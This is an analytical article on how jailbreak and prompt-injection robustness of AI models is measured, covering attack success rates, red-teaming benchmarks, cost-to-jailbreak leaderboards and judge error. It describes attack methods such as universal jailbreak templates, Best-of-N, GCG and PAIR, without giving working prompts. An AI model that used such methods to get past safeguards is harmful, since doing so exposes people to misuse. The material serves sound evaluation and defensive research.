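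By the rule of three, zero successes in 2,826 requests would put the upper limit on Fable 5.1's own rate at about 0.1%. That limit is too optimistic, because the requests come from only 40 scenarios and the classifier decided which requests reached Fable 5.1. The attacks it let through may have been the less dangerous ones. Customers assessing the risk of using the product need the combined rate of 56.87%, since the fallback is part of the product. Measuring how well Fable 5.1 itself resists injections would require testing it with the classifier off.

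The fallback also complicates comparisons between cards. According to Digital Applied (2026), the success rate for coding attacks on Fable 5 was 0.41% in Anthropic's June card, with 200 attempts per scenario. In the September card, it was 9.70% on the older attacker, with fallbacks included. Opus 4.8 handled 99% of the Fable 5 requests that received a valid response. But the June rate for Opus 4.8 was only 2.09%, so the change of model does not seem enough to explain the rise, and the attacker or the settings may also have changed. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had allowed the model to think, so those older figures can't be reliably compared with the corrected ones.

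### Three versions of a browser test

Anthropic has changed its own browser test so much that the results can't be read as a trend. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per web environment and had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the results. The judge missed almost no successful attacks but sometimes counted failures as successes, so the rates were probably too high. For Opus 4.6, the attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios, and a program checked whether the harmful action had happened. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic used 110 environments and reused attacks developed against Opus 4.7.

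In the first two versions, Anthropic counted only injections that the agent encountered. This prevents an agent from looking robust just because it failed to reach the page containing the injection. In the third, Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always encounters the attack.

In the version with 389 scenarios, the success rates per attempt and per scenario together show whether successes were concentrated in particular scenarios. With extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6.40% of attempts and 18.77% of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 6.40% chance of success, ten attempts would have broken 48% of the scenarios. Dividing the two rates gives an average of about 3.4 successes in ten attempts for each broken scenario, so once an attack worked in a scenario, others tended to work there too. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 0.29% and 2.06%,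 or about 1.4 successes per broken scenario.

Safeguards brought these rates so low that single scenarios decided the comparisons. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 with its new safeguards outperformed Opus 4.5 with the previous ones. Attacks succeeded in 0.77% of scenarios (three of 389) for Opus 4.6 and 1.03% (four) for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did slightly better with the previous safeguards, with attacks succeeding in one scenario. The stronger argument for the new safeguards is that they raise 15 times fewer false alarms in real use.

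On the newest version, attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts, across 10 of the 110 environments. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded. Even with no successes in 110 environments, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7% of similar environments. That limit applies only to attacks like these, which were written for an older model and never adjusted to the safeguards.

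### Comparing developers

Attack success rates from different companies' system cards can seldom be compared, because each company chooses its own attacker. OpenAI, for example, has trained a red-teaming model called GPT-Red. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), GPT-Red succeeds more often than human red-teamers, and OpenAI used it in training to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection. A success rate for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 would not be comparable with one for Shade against a Claude model. A model also tends to resist an attacker it was trained against better than an unfamiliar one.

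Shared benchmarks are a better basis for comparison. Gray Swan's newer Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark runs the same attacks on models from several companies. Gray Swan built it with model developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. The version in Anthropic's September card has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

| Model | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifteen attempts |
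|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among the other companies' models, at 9.2% within fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Differences that large are unlikely to come from the choice of scenarios alone, but the test conditions also differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their general classifiers on and their special injection safeguards off. It tested the others through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the recent competitions, because the benchmark contains attacks tailored to them and would make them look weaker than models nobody had targeted.

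For Fable 5.1, the simple formula is almost exactly right. Gray Swan recorded 5 breaks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and from this rate the formula predicts 0.7% at ten attempts and 1.0% at fifteen. The close match does not mean that the scenarios are equally hard, because with so few breaks, the fifteen-attempt rate would differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point between having them all in one scenario and having them spread over five.

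For Fable 5, Anthropic reports a success rate of 1.13% when the fallback model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 itself did, but no weighted average of those two rates can equal the 0.6% in the table. Anthropic may have averaged over runs in one place and over scenarios in the other, which would give different results if the scenarios contributed unequal numbers of runs.

Two models' rates on a shared benchmark are comparable only if both models faced the same version. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within fifteen attempts for Opus 5 when the model launched in July. By September, its rate for the same number of attempts was 4.8%. In between, the comparison had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had begun to include fallbacks. Comparing a rival's September rate with Opus 5's July rate would exaggerate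 the gap between the two models.

Readers can compare the 4.8% with the other fifteen-attempt rates from the same September run, with the caveat about safeguards, but not with any of the Shade results or with Opus 4.5's 63% on ART, which allowed a hundred attempts and used a different set of attacks.

### One attempt: the Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website, collects the company's safety tests of 78 model releases. For chemical and biological misuse, its headline measure is the chance of a break within one attempt, or ASR@1. The attacks are jailbreaks, some of which use a single message and others a longer conversation. In early December 2026, the tracker listed these scores for three November releases:

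| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

On chemical misuse, a single attack is about four times as likely to succeed against Neon as against Astra. As with the hypothetical Models A and B, more attempts could widen Astra's lead or reverse it. If every request to Astra had a 1.4% chance of success, its rate would reach 51% by the fiftieth attempt, while Neon's would stay at 5.7% if all its failures came from a few requests that work every time. Systems tested on Gray Swan's own injection benchmarks show both patterns, so the headline ranking is reliable only for attackers who try once.

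The headline scores have no confidence intervals. If each came from, say, 500 independent attacks, the 95% intervals for chemical misuse would be 0.7% to 2.9% for Astra and 4.0% to 8.1% for Neon, a clear difference. Sol's would be 1.3% to 4.0%, which overlaps Astra's too much to support a ranking of the two OpenAI models. If the 500 included several attacks on the same request, they would not be fully independent, and all three intervals would be wider.

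The success rate at one attempt is still a sensible headline figure for some purposes. It takes the least testing to estimate, lets Gray Swan compare 54 models on equal terms, and reflects the risk from a casual user who copies a jailbreak from the internet and gives up if it fails. It is a poor measure of the risk from the determined attacker people usually have in mind when they worry about chemical weapons.

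### Breaks per message, per conversation and per person

The attacks in these benchmarks come from Gray Swan's Arena, where the public competes to break anonymous models for prizes. The tracker lists 4,508 red-teamers in the Arena, of whom 1,179 achieved a break, and 5.7 million messages, which produced 157,308 breaks.

These counts probably describe Hazard Hunt November '26, a competition that ran from November 16 to 27, because they appear below its entry. However, the entry lists 24 models and the counts refer to 26. The counts cannot cover the whole Arena, which has had 8.5 million conversations with 147 models since September 2024, and therefore at least that many messages.

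The same counts yield several rates:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks per message | 157,308 / 5.7 million | 2.8% |
| Participants with at least one break | 1,179 / 4,508 | 26% |
| Breaks per successful participant | 157,308 / 1,179 | 133 |
| Messages per participant | 5.7 million / 4,508 | 1,264 |

A company estimating how many breaks to expect from a given volume of hostile traffic would start from the 2.8%, while someone estimating what fraction of motivated people can break at least one of these models would start from the 26%. Neither rate can be calculated from the other. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a participant would be more likely than not to have a break after 25 messages, and practically certain to have one after 1,264. Yet 74% of participants never had one. Most of them must have sent far fewer messages than the average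 or been much less skilled than the people who succeeded, and probably both.

The 26% also depends on how much effort participants made. It combines people who sent three messages with people who worked through all 12 days, so it does not estimate the chance that a person succeeds in a day or a week. That estimate would require Gray Swan to publish the share of participants with a break by hours worked or messages sent, and to treat those who gave up as censored results.

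The rate per message has a different weakness, because it depends on which models participants choose to attack. Across the competition, it ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attackers sent half their messages to each of those two models, the combined rate would be 5.9%. If they sent nine-tenths to Terra, it would be 1.4%. The overall rate may therefore change from one competition to the next because of the scoring rules or the mix of models, even if every model is as robust as before. Rates for single models avoid this problem, though stronger attackers may still prefer certain targets.

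A message is also a smaller unit than an attack, since some jailbreaks build up over several messages. The early messages count as failures even when the conversation ends in a break. If conversations averaged four messages and never contained more than one break, a rate of 2.8% per message would be 11% per conversation. The tracker uses "attempt" to mean a user's message in the Arena, but its misuse benchmarks include multi-turn attacks, where an attempt is presumably the whole attack.

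In an earlier contest, the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan divided breaks by chats instead. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, had 3,029 breaks in 63,831 chats, or 4.75%, and Llama 3.3 70B came last with 4,951 in 76,228, or 6.49%. The change of unit alone could explain why these rates are higher than the recent 2.8%. Gray Swan added two models near the end of the contest, and participants made fewer attempts on them. Dividing by chats adjusts for the smaller volume but not for the timing. Participants had less time to learn the new models' weaknesses, but they started with attacks already refined on the other models.

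The definition of a break has also varied. In another Arena challenge, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if a panel of judges decided that it worked in every one of several test cases. About 7% of submissions met that standard. This is higher than the 2.8% rate per message, even though the rule is stricter than usual, perhaps because people try out an attack before submitting it, while a count of messages includes their failed attempts.

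## Time and cost until a breach: FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimates in dollars how much work it takes to break a model, which a break rate does not measure. Its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. According to the launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one for either model would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

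### How FAR.AI ran the test

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million templates. An attacker can insert any harmful request into a template. A program drew 1,000 templates at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. All the templates were fixed in advance, so none of the attacks adapted to a model's replies.

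The list had 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A template counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. That threshold is lower than the usual "nearly all", but it was stricter in practice because the automated judge missed 24% of the real successes in a sample that people also labelled. If the judge missed successes at the same rate across all requests, a template would have to work on about 98% of them to score 75%.

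To save money, the researchers first tried each template on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain only if it worked on at least four. They tested the templates that passed on 24 new requests, with the same 50% threshold, and then tested those that passed again on the full 72. With one try per request, the first round alone took 60,000 prompts per model. That round would have rejected few good templates, since one that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing.

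| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Among 500 expert templates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The researchers also tested three older models. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood the attacks. On the third, Grok 4.3, ten of the expert templates were universal jailbreaks for biology. None of the ten worked on Grok 4.5, but it did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they come out, but the July results cover none of the November releases in Gray Swan's tracker.

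A model that was not breached in this test could still give a harmful answer. When the researchers sent each request ten times without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the cyber requests at least once. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini answered one, and Fable 5 answered none.

### From a success rate to a price

The $58 for Grok is the total cost of the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. The search therefore cost about $3,650, or $3.65 per template. For Gemini, the same calculation gives about $5 per template.

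An attacker who draws templates at random until one works faces the same problem as an attacker who repeats a request. If each draw has an independent chance $p$ of success, the number of draws $N$ up to and including the first success follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(N=k) = (1-p)^{k-1}p$$

The mean $m$ of this distribution has a simple derivation. The attacker always pays for one draw. With probability $1-p$ it fails, and the attacker is back at the start with $m$ more draws to expect:

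$$m = 1 + (1-p)m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{1}{p}$$

For Grok, 6.3% of the random templates worked, so finding one that works takes about 16 tries on average, which costs $58 at $3.65 per template. For Gemini, 1.8% worked, so it takes 56 tries on average.

Most attackers would pay less than the mean, because a few long searches raise it. The median is 11 templates for Grok and 39 for Gemini, or roughly $40 and $195. About one attacker in twenty would need more than 46 templates for Grok and spend more than about $170. The means are also uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval for Gemini's 18 successes in 1,000 is 1.1% to 2.8%, which corresponds to a mean cost of about $180 to $440.

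Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for an attacker who wants to be sure that a jailbreak is reliable. This attacker tries each template on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on 103. The calculation gives near-duplicates less weight than separate discoveries, since ten variations on one idea expose a model less than ten different ideas do. By this method, a cyber jailbreak for Grok costs $206, compared with $24 in the announcement, which uses the simple average. The cost rises to $954 if the attacker skips the quick screen and runs the full test on every template.

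These three prices differ by a factor of 40, although the model and its safeguards are the same. The ranking of models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their calculation one at a time, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

The announcement also overstates what $58 buys. It describes an attack that worked across every domain tested, but the technical report counts a template that is universal within only one domain. The report found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

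### What a search without a find can show

An average cost can't be calculated for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because no attack on them succeeded. Their results are censored, so only a lower limit is available. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 random templates puts the upper limit on the share that work at about 0.3%, so the mean search would take at least 333 templates. That minimum is 21 times Grok's mean and 6 times Gemini's. At the 0.3% limit, 300,000 out of 100 million templates would still work.

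FAR.AI reports a gap of more than a hundredfold in dollars, but the two figures it compares are on different scales. Timm and colleagues give the same lower limit, $14,200, wherever they found no universal jailbreak, including for Grok in biology, even though their formula uses each model's own price per attempt. When a search finds nothing, the rule of three puts the mean cost of a find at no less than a third of what the search cost. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on the whole random search against Grok, so under the simple average the lower limit for biology could be at most about $1,200. The number of templates is a safer basis for comparing the four models.

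Timm and colleagues also write that they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. But the rule of three puts a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could spend less. If 0.3% of templates worked, an attacker would have a 63% chance of finding one before spending the average amount, and a 5% chance of finding one in the first 17 templates.

### Searches that stop at different times

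FAR.AI tried the same templates on every model, so the searches that found nothing all stopped at the same point. Human testing is less uniform, and a search may end because the testers run out of time. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when patients leave a trial or are still alive when it ends. They use a survival curve, $S(t)$, which here is the share of searches that would still be without a breach after an amount of effort $t$. For repeated attempts on a list of requests, the curve's value after $n$ attempts is the surviving share, $1-\text{ASR@}n$.

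The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the curve even when some searches stop early. At each time $t_i$ when a breach occurs, the tester counts the searches still running just before it, $n_i$, and the breaches at that moment, $d_i$. The estimate is the product of the shares that got past each of these times:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Suppose ten equally skilled people each search for a universal jailbreak. Five succeed, after 2, 4, 8, 12 and 20 hours. The other five stop after 5, 10, 24, 40 and 40 hours without finding one.

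| Hours | Searches still running | Breaches | Share that get past this time | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 12 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 55% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 41% |

The person who stopped after 5 hours counts among those still searching at 2 and 4 hours, but not at 8. The method uses the five hours in which that person found nothing and requires no guess about what would have happened next. The estimated survival first falls below one half at 20 hours, so that is the median time to a breach.

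Averaging only the five successful searches gives 9.2 hours, which makes the model look far too weak. Dividing all 165 hours of searching by the five breaches gives 33 hours per breach, the same kind of calculation as FAR.AI's $58. This method accounts correctly for the unfinished searches if the chance of a breach stays the same from hour to hour. Kaplan-Meier does not need that assumption, but ten searches are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% interval for the 41% runs from about 10% to 71%.

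The method assumes that people stop for reasons unrelated to how close they are to a breach. A fixed deadline meets this assumption. But if people give up because nothing is working, the remaining searches are the promising ones, and the curve falls too quickly.

### When the mean is infinite

A mean can be calculated from a survival curve. The attacker makes attempt number $n+1$ only if the first $n$ have all failed, so the expected number of attempts is the sum of the chances of getting that far:

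$$E[N] = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} S(n)$$

If the model never fails on some requests, the curve levels off above zero and the sum is infinite. The hypothetical Model B always fails on two requests and never on the other 98, so its mean number of attempts until a breach is infinite, even though an attacker can breach it on the first attempt with either of those two requests.

The mean number of attempts to a breach can be infinite even if every request eventually breaks. Suppose the requests' success probabilities per attempt are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution with $\alpha=\beta=1$. The share of requests still unbroken after $n$ attempts is then $1/(n+1)$. Half of the requests break on the first attempt, so the median is 1, but the mean is $1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\dots$, which grows without limit. The average a tester measures therefore depends on when they give up.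 With a limit of 100 attempts per request, they will use 5.2 on average, and with a limit of 10,000 they will use 9.8.

For any Beta distribution, the mean number of attempts is the average of $1/p$:

$$E[N] = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{p}\,f(p)\,dp = \frac{\alpha+\beta-1}{\alpha-1} \quad\text{if } \alpha>1, \qquad \text{and infinite if } \alpha \le 1$$

The reason is the long tail of hard requests. The share of requests still unbroken after $n$ attempts falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$, and when $\alpha$ is 1 or less, it falls too slowly for the mean number of attempts to be finite. For random variation on Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues' estimate of $\alpha$ was below 1 with both judges, so the fitted mean is infinite. Yet that attack broke about 98% of the requests within 1,000 attempts, so a ranking by mean would make one of the easier models to break look impossible to break.

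If every request on a finite list has some chance of causing a breach, the mean number of attempts until a breach is finite, but the hardest request may account for almost all of it. For example, if 99 requests each have a 10% chance per attempt and one has a one-in-a-million chance, the mean is about 10,000 attempts and the median is 7.

The median is usable in all these cases if at least half of the searches end in a breach. If fewer do, a tester can report the effort by which 10% had succeeded, or publish the whole curve of success against effort. The early part of the curve is the easiest to measure and the most important to a developer worried about attacks that take little effort.

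### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measures effort in expert time. It compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that experts attacked to get help with biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested.

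The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The claim rests on only two systems, with one time each. The institute does not state how many testers contributed to either time. If each time came from a single search, and search times followed an exponential distribution (the continuous counterpart of the geometric), the 95% interval for the ratio of the two average times would run from about 1 to about 1,600. Two equally strong systems would produce times at least this far apart in about 5% of comparisons.

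Experts' search times probably vary less than that, and other evidence also suggests that the second system was harder to break. The testers used a publicly known weakness to break the first but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. Even so, the comparison cannot show how fast safeguards are improving in general. The institute cautions that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are measured. Xander Davies, who works there, gives an example of the difference between kinds of misuse in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025): a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

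### Whose effort, and with what tools

Measures of effort are attractive because they are close to what a defender can hope to change. The institute argues that safeguards can delay misuse, though not prevent all of it, and so leave time to strengthen other defences. A median of 20 expert hours until a breach gives a starting point for estimating that delay, which a success rate of 1% does not.

The effort needed for a breach depends on the attacker as much as on the model. In FAR.AI's test, 6.3% of the random templates worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. Someone as skilled as that expert would need one or two templates on average, compared with 16 random templates for Grok and 56 for Gemini. Only one person wrote the expert templates, so the results don't show how much experts differ from one another.

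The time and cost of a breach also depend on the attacker's tools. FAR.AI's prices cover the model's usage fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, but not the work of building it. The prices also depend on what the provider charges, so a developer could make a jailbreak more expensive by raising its fees, without improving the safeguards. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, though they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had introduced one, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A tool like that replaces part of an expert's seven hours of work with computer time.

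A published method can also quickly make an old figure obsolete. The institute's jailbreak took only ten minutes because someone else had already found the method. The seven-hour figure would have fallen too if the testers had released their method, at least until the developer blocked it.

Both models that withstood the July testing have been jailbroken at other times. The UK institute had already jailbroken Fable 5 for single cyber questions. In August, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reported a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive and a co-author of the leaderboard report.

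## When the judge is wrong: an audit of human-labelled responses

The automated judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard missed about a quarter of the successful attacks, which makes a model look safer than it is. A judge can also mark harmless responses as successes, which makes a model look less safe than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on thousands of responses and concluded that the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip.

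### The audit

Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open models with 100 requests from HarmBench. The simplest of their five attacks sent the request unaltered and sampled several responses. GCG is the search-based attack from the Llama 2 comparison, and GCG-REINFORCE is a variant that uses a judge's scores to guide the search. PAIR has a second model rewrite the prompt after each failure. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 random variations of the request.

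The StrongREJECT judge screened the responses, and people labelled only those it had flagged, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). They counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful, a broad definition that includes partial help and instructions that would not work in practice. Four other judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier) then scored the labelled responses.

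StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 labelled responses, but human labellers judged 5,205 of them (78%) harmless and 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper describes 78% as harmful, but the researchers evidently swapped the two percentages, since they also report that higher labels on the 1-to-5 scale were rarer. The paper also gives the total number of labels as both 6,442 and 6,642. The second must be right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and outside annotators labelled 4,272.

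The researchers measured accuracy on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. HarmBench's classifier was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests. A stricter or looser threshold would not have helped much. Given one harmful and one harmless response from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored the harmful one higher between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

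### Hard cases only

These accuracies describe hard cases. Most attacks end in a plain refusal, which almost any judge recognises, and the screening removed those responses.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals and 100, including 22 harmful ones, get past the first judge's screening. A second judge that recognises every refusal but guesses on the other 100 would judge about 950 of the 1,000 correctly, an accuracy of 95%. It would still measure the attack success rate poorly, flagging 50 responses, 11 of them harmful, and reporting a rate of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%. The "coin flip" claim is therefore wrong about how often judges err overall, but the errors fall on the responses that determine a low success rate.

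Judges do much better on a less selective set. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) used 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench's validation set. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models acting as judges were about as precise (81% to 94%), but they flagged only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. The success rate a judge produces equals the true rate multiplied by the share of harmful responses it flags and divided by its precision. The classifier would therefore overstate the success rate by about 17%, while the weakest chat model would give less than a tenth of the true rate.

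Small judge models can miss even more. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) describes graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters that under-reported jailbreak success by a factor of more than 20. On one set of responses, these graders found no compliance, while larger judges and human annotators found a substantial amount.

### How Best-of-N fell from first to last

Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. In one setting, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the correction and the lowest after it. They attribute this to the large number of responses Best-of-N generates, each of which gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

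The correction has two weaknesses. First, it treats every broken request as if it had only one flagged response. A request with several flagged responses is broken if any of them is harmful, so the corrected rate may be too low. Second, the correction removes false positives without adding the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed. The audit could not estimate how many there were, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag.

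Granite Guardian and HarmBench's classifier judged the same four million responses from a small Qwen2.5 model. Granite flagged 4.4% and HarmBench's classifier flagged 0.3%. Biroli then labelled 500 of the responses by hand without seeing the verdicts, and left out 37 as too uncertain to classify. The last column of the table below extrapolates from the labelled samples.

| Flagged by | Responses | Harmful among those labelled | Estimated harmful responses |
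|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 5,092 | 84 of 96 | 4,500 |
| Granite only | 169,052 | 13 of 187 | 20,400 |
| HarmBench only | 6,118 | 61 of 84 | 4,400 |
| Neither | 3,819,738 | 3 of 96 | 119,000 |

Only 14% of the responses that Granite flagged were harmful. Multiplying its raw rate of 4.4% by this precision gives a corrected rate of 0.6%. But the estimates in the last column add up to 3.7% of all responses, because the unflagged group is so large that the small share of harmful responses in it outnumbers all those the judges flagged. The estimate for that group is based on only three harmful responses among 96, and the 95% interval for that row alone puts the total between about 1.8% and 9%. Even the low end is about three times the corrected rate. Granite's raw rate was closer to the 3.7% estimate than the corrected rate was, but only because its false positives and false negatives nearly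 cancelled out.

### From the measured rate to the true one

A full correction has to account for both kinds of error. Let $a$ be the true rate, the share of responses that are harmful. The judge flags a share TPR (its true positive rate) of the harmful responses, and a share FPR (its false positive rate) of the remaining $1-a$. The measured rate $r$ is the sum:

$$r = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

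Collecting the terms in $a$ gives $r = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,a$, which can be solved for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

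Chouldechova and colleagues use the first formula to show how a judge can make two equally unsafe systems look different. Attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. But its mistakes are mostly missed successes on the first system and false alarms on the second. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | First system | Second system |
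|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

A reader would conclude that the second system is easier to break, and more attempts would only make the reader more confident. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the same judge scores both systems with the same overall accuracy.

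Judges have different error rates on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of responding safely that two judges often mistook for compliance. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes that left a response just as harmful could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A model's writing habits alone might therefore make it look safer.

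Error rates also vary with the subject. When Timm and colleagues checked the leaderboard's judge against 600 human labels, it had missed 33% of the real successes in biology but only 11% in cyber. With the judge's overall false positive rate of 2.3%, a true success rate of 50% in both domains would appear as about 35% in biology and 45% in cyber. If the judge missed a third of successes on every template, even a template that worked on every biology request would score 67% on average and usually fall below the leaderboard's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Some templates did pass in biology on Grok 4.3, so the judge must have missed fewer successes on those. Still, finding no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber would be.

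### One set of responses, two scores

Changing the judge can change the attack success rate as much as changing the model. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model ready-made attacks and reports a success rate for each category of attack. Most of its judges are fixed rules, such as a search for refusal phrases. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models and scored each one with both Garak's own judge and the language model Grok 4.1.

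The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 categories. They disagreed on more than half in six categories, and on 97% in one. They may have disagreed partly because they were measuring different things, since Garak's rules are specific to each category while Grok used one general description of a successful attack.

To decide which judge was right, Erez and colleagues asked a third model, GPT-5.2, to score the responses in those 22 categories. Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 89% of the time, and Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time. The first author also labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. This reasonably supports using GPT-5.2 as the reference, but the comparison overstates Grok's accuracy if the two language models tend to make the same mistakes. Garak's rules did better than Grok in four categories.

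The paper's headline figure, that scanner rates can vary by up to 33% in either direction, is a worst case. The researchers took the measured rate, then added and subtracted the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. A rate would move that far only if every disagreement moved it in the same direction. In practice, some of the errors would cancel out, as Granite's did.

### When the correction makes things worse

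The Rogan-Gladen estimator requires the judge's TPR and FPR, which testers usually estimate from a limited number of human labels. Suppose a judge flags 20% of 1,000 responses. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses that people have labelled, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 10%. The corrected rate is $(0.20-0.10)/(0.90-0.10)$, or 12.5%.

Let $M$ be the number of responses the judge scored, and $L_1$ and $L_0$ the numbers of harmful and harmless responses that people labelled. If all of these are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

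$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{M}+(1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{L_0}+a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{L_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 20%. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would run from about 9% to 16%. Scoring more responses would hardly help, since four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate. When most responses are harmless, even a small error in estimating that rate affects many verdicts. Lee and colleagues therefore advise labelling more harmless responses than harmful ones, in this case about four to one, which narrows the interval from 7.2 points either side to 6.1 with the same 200 labels.

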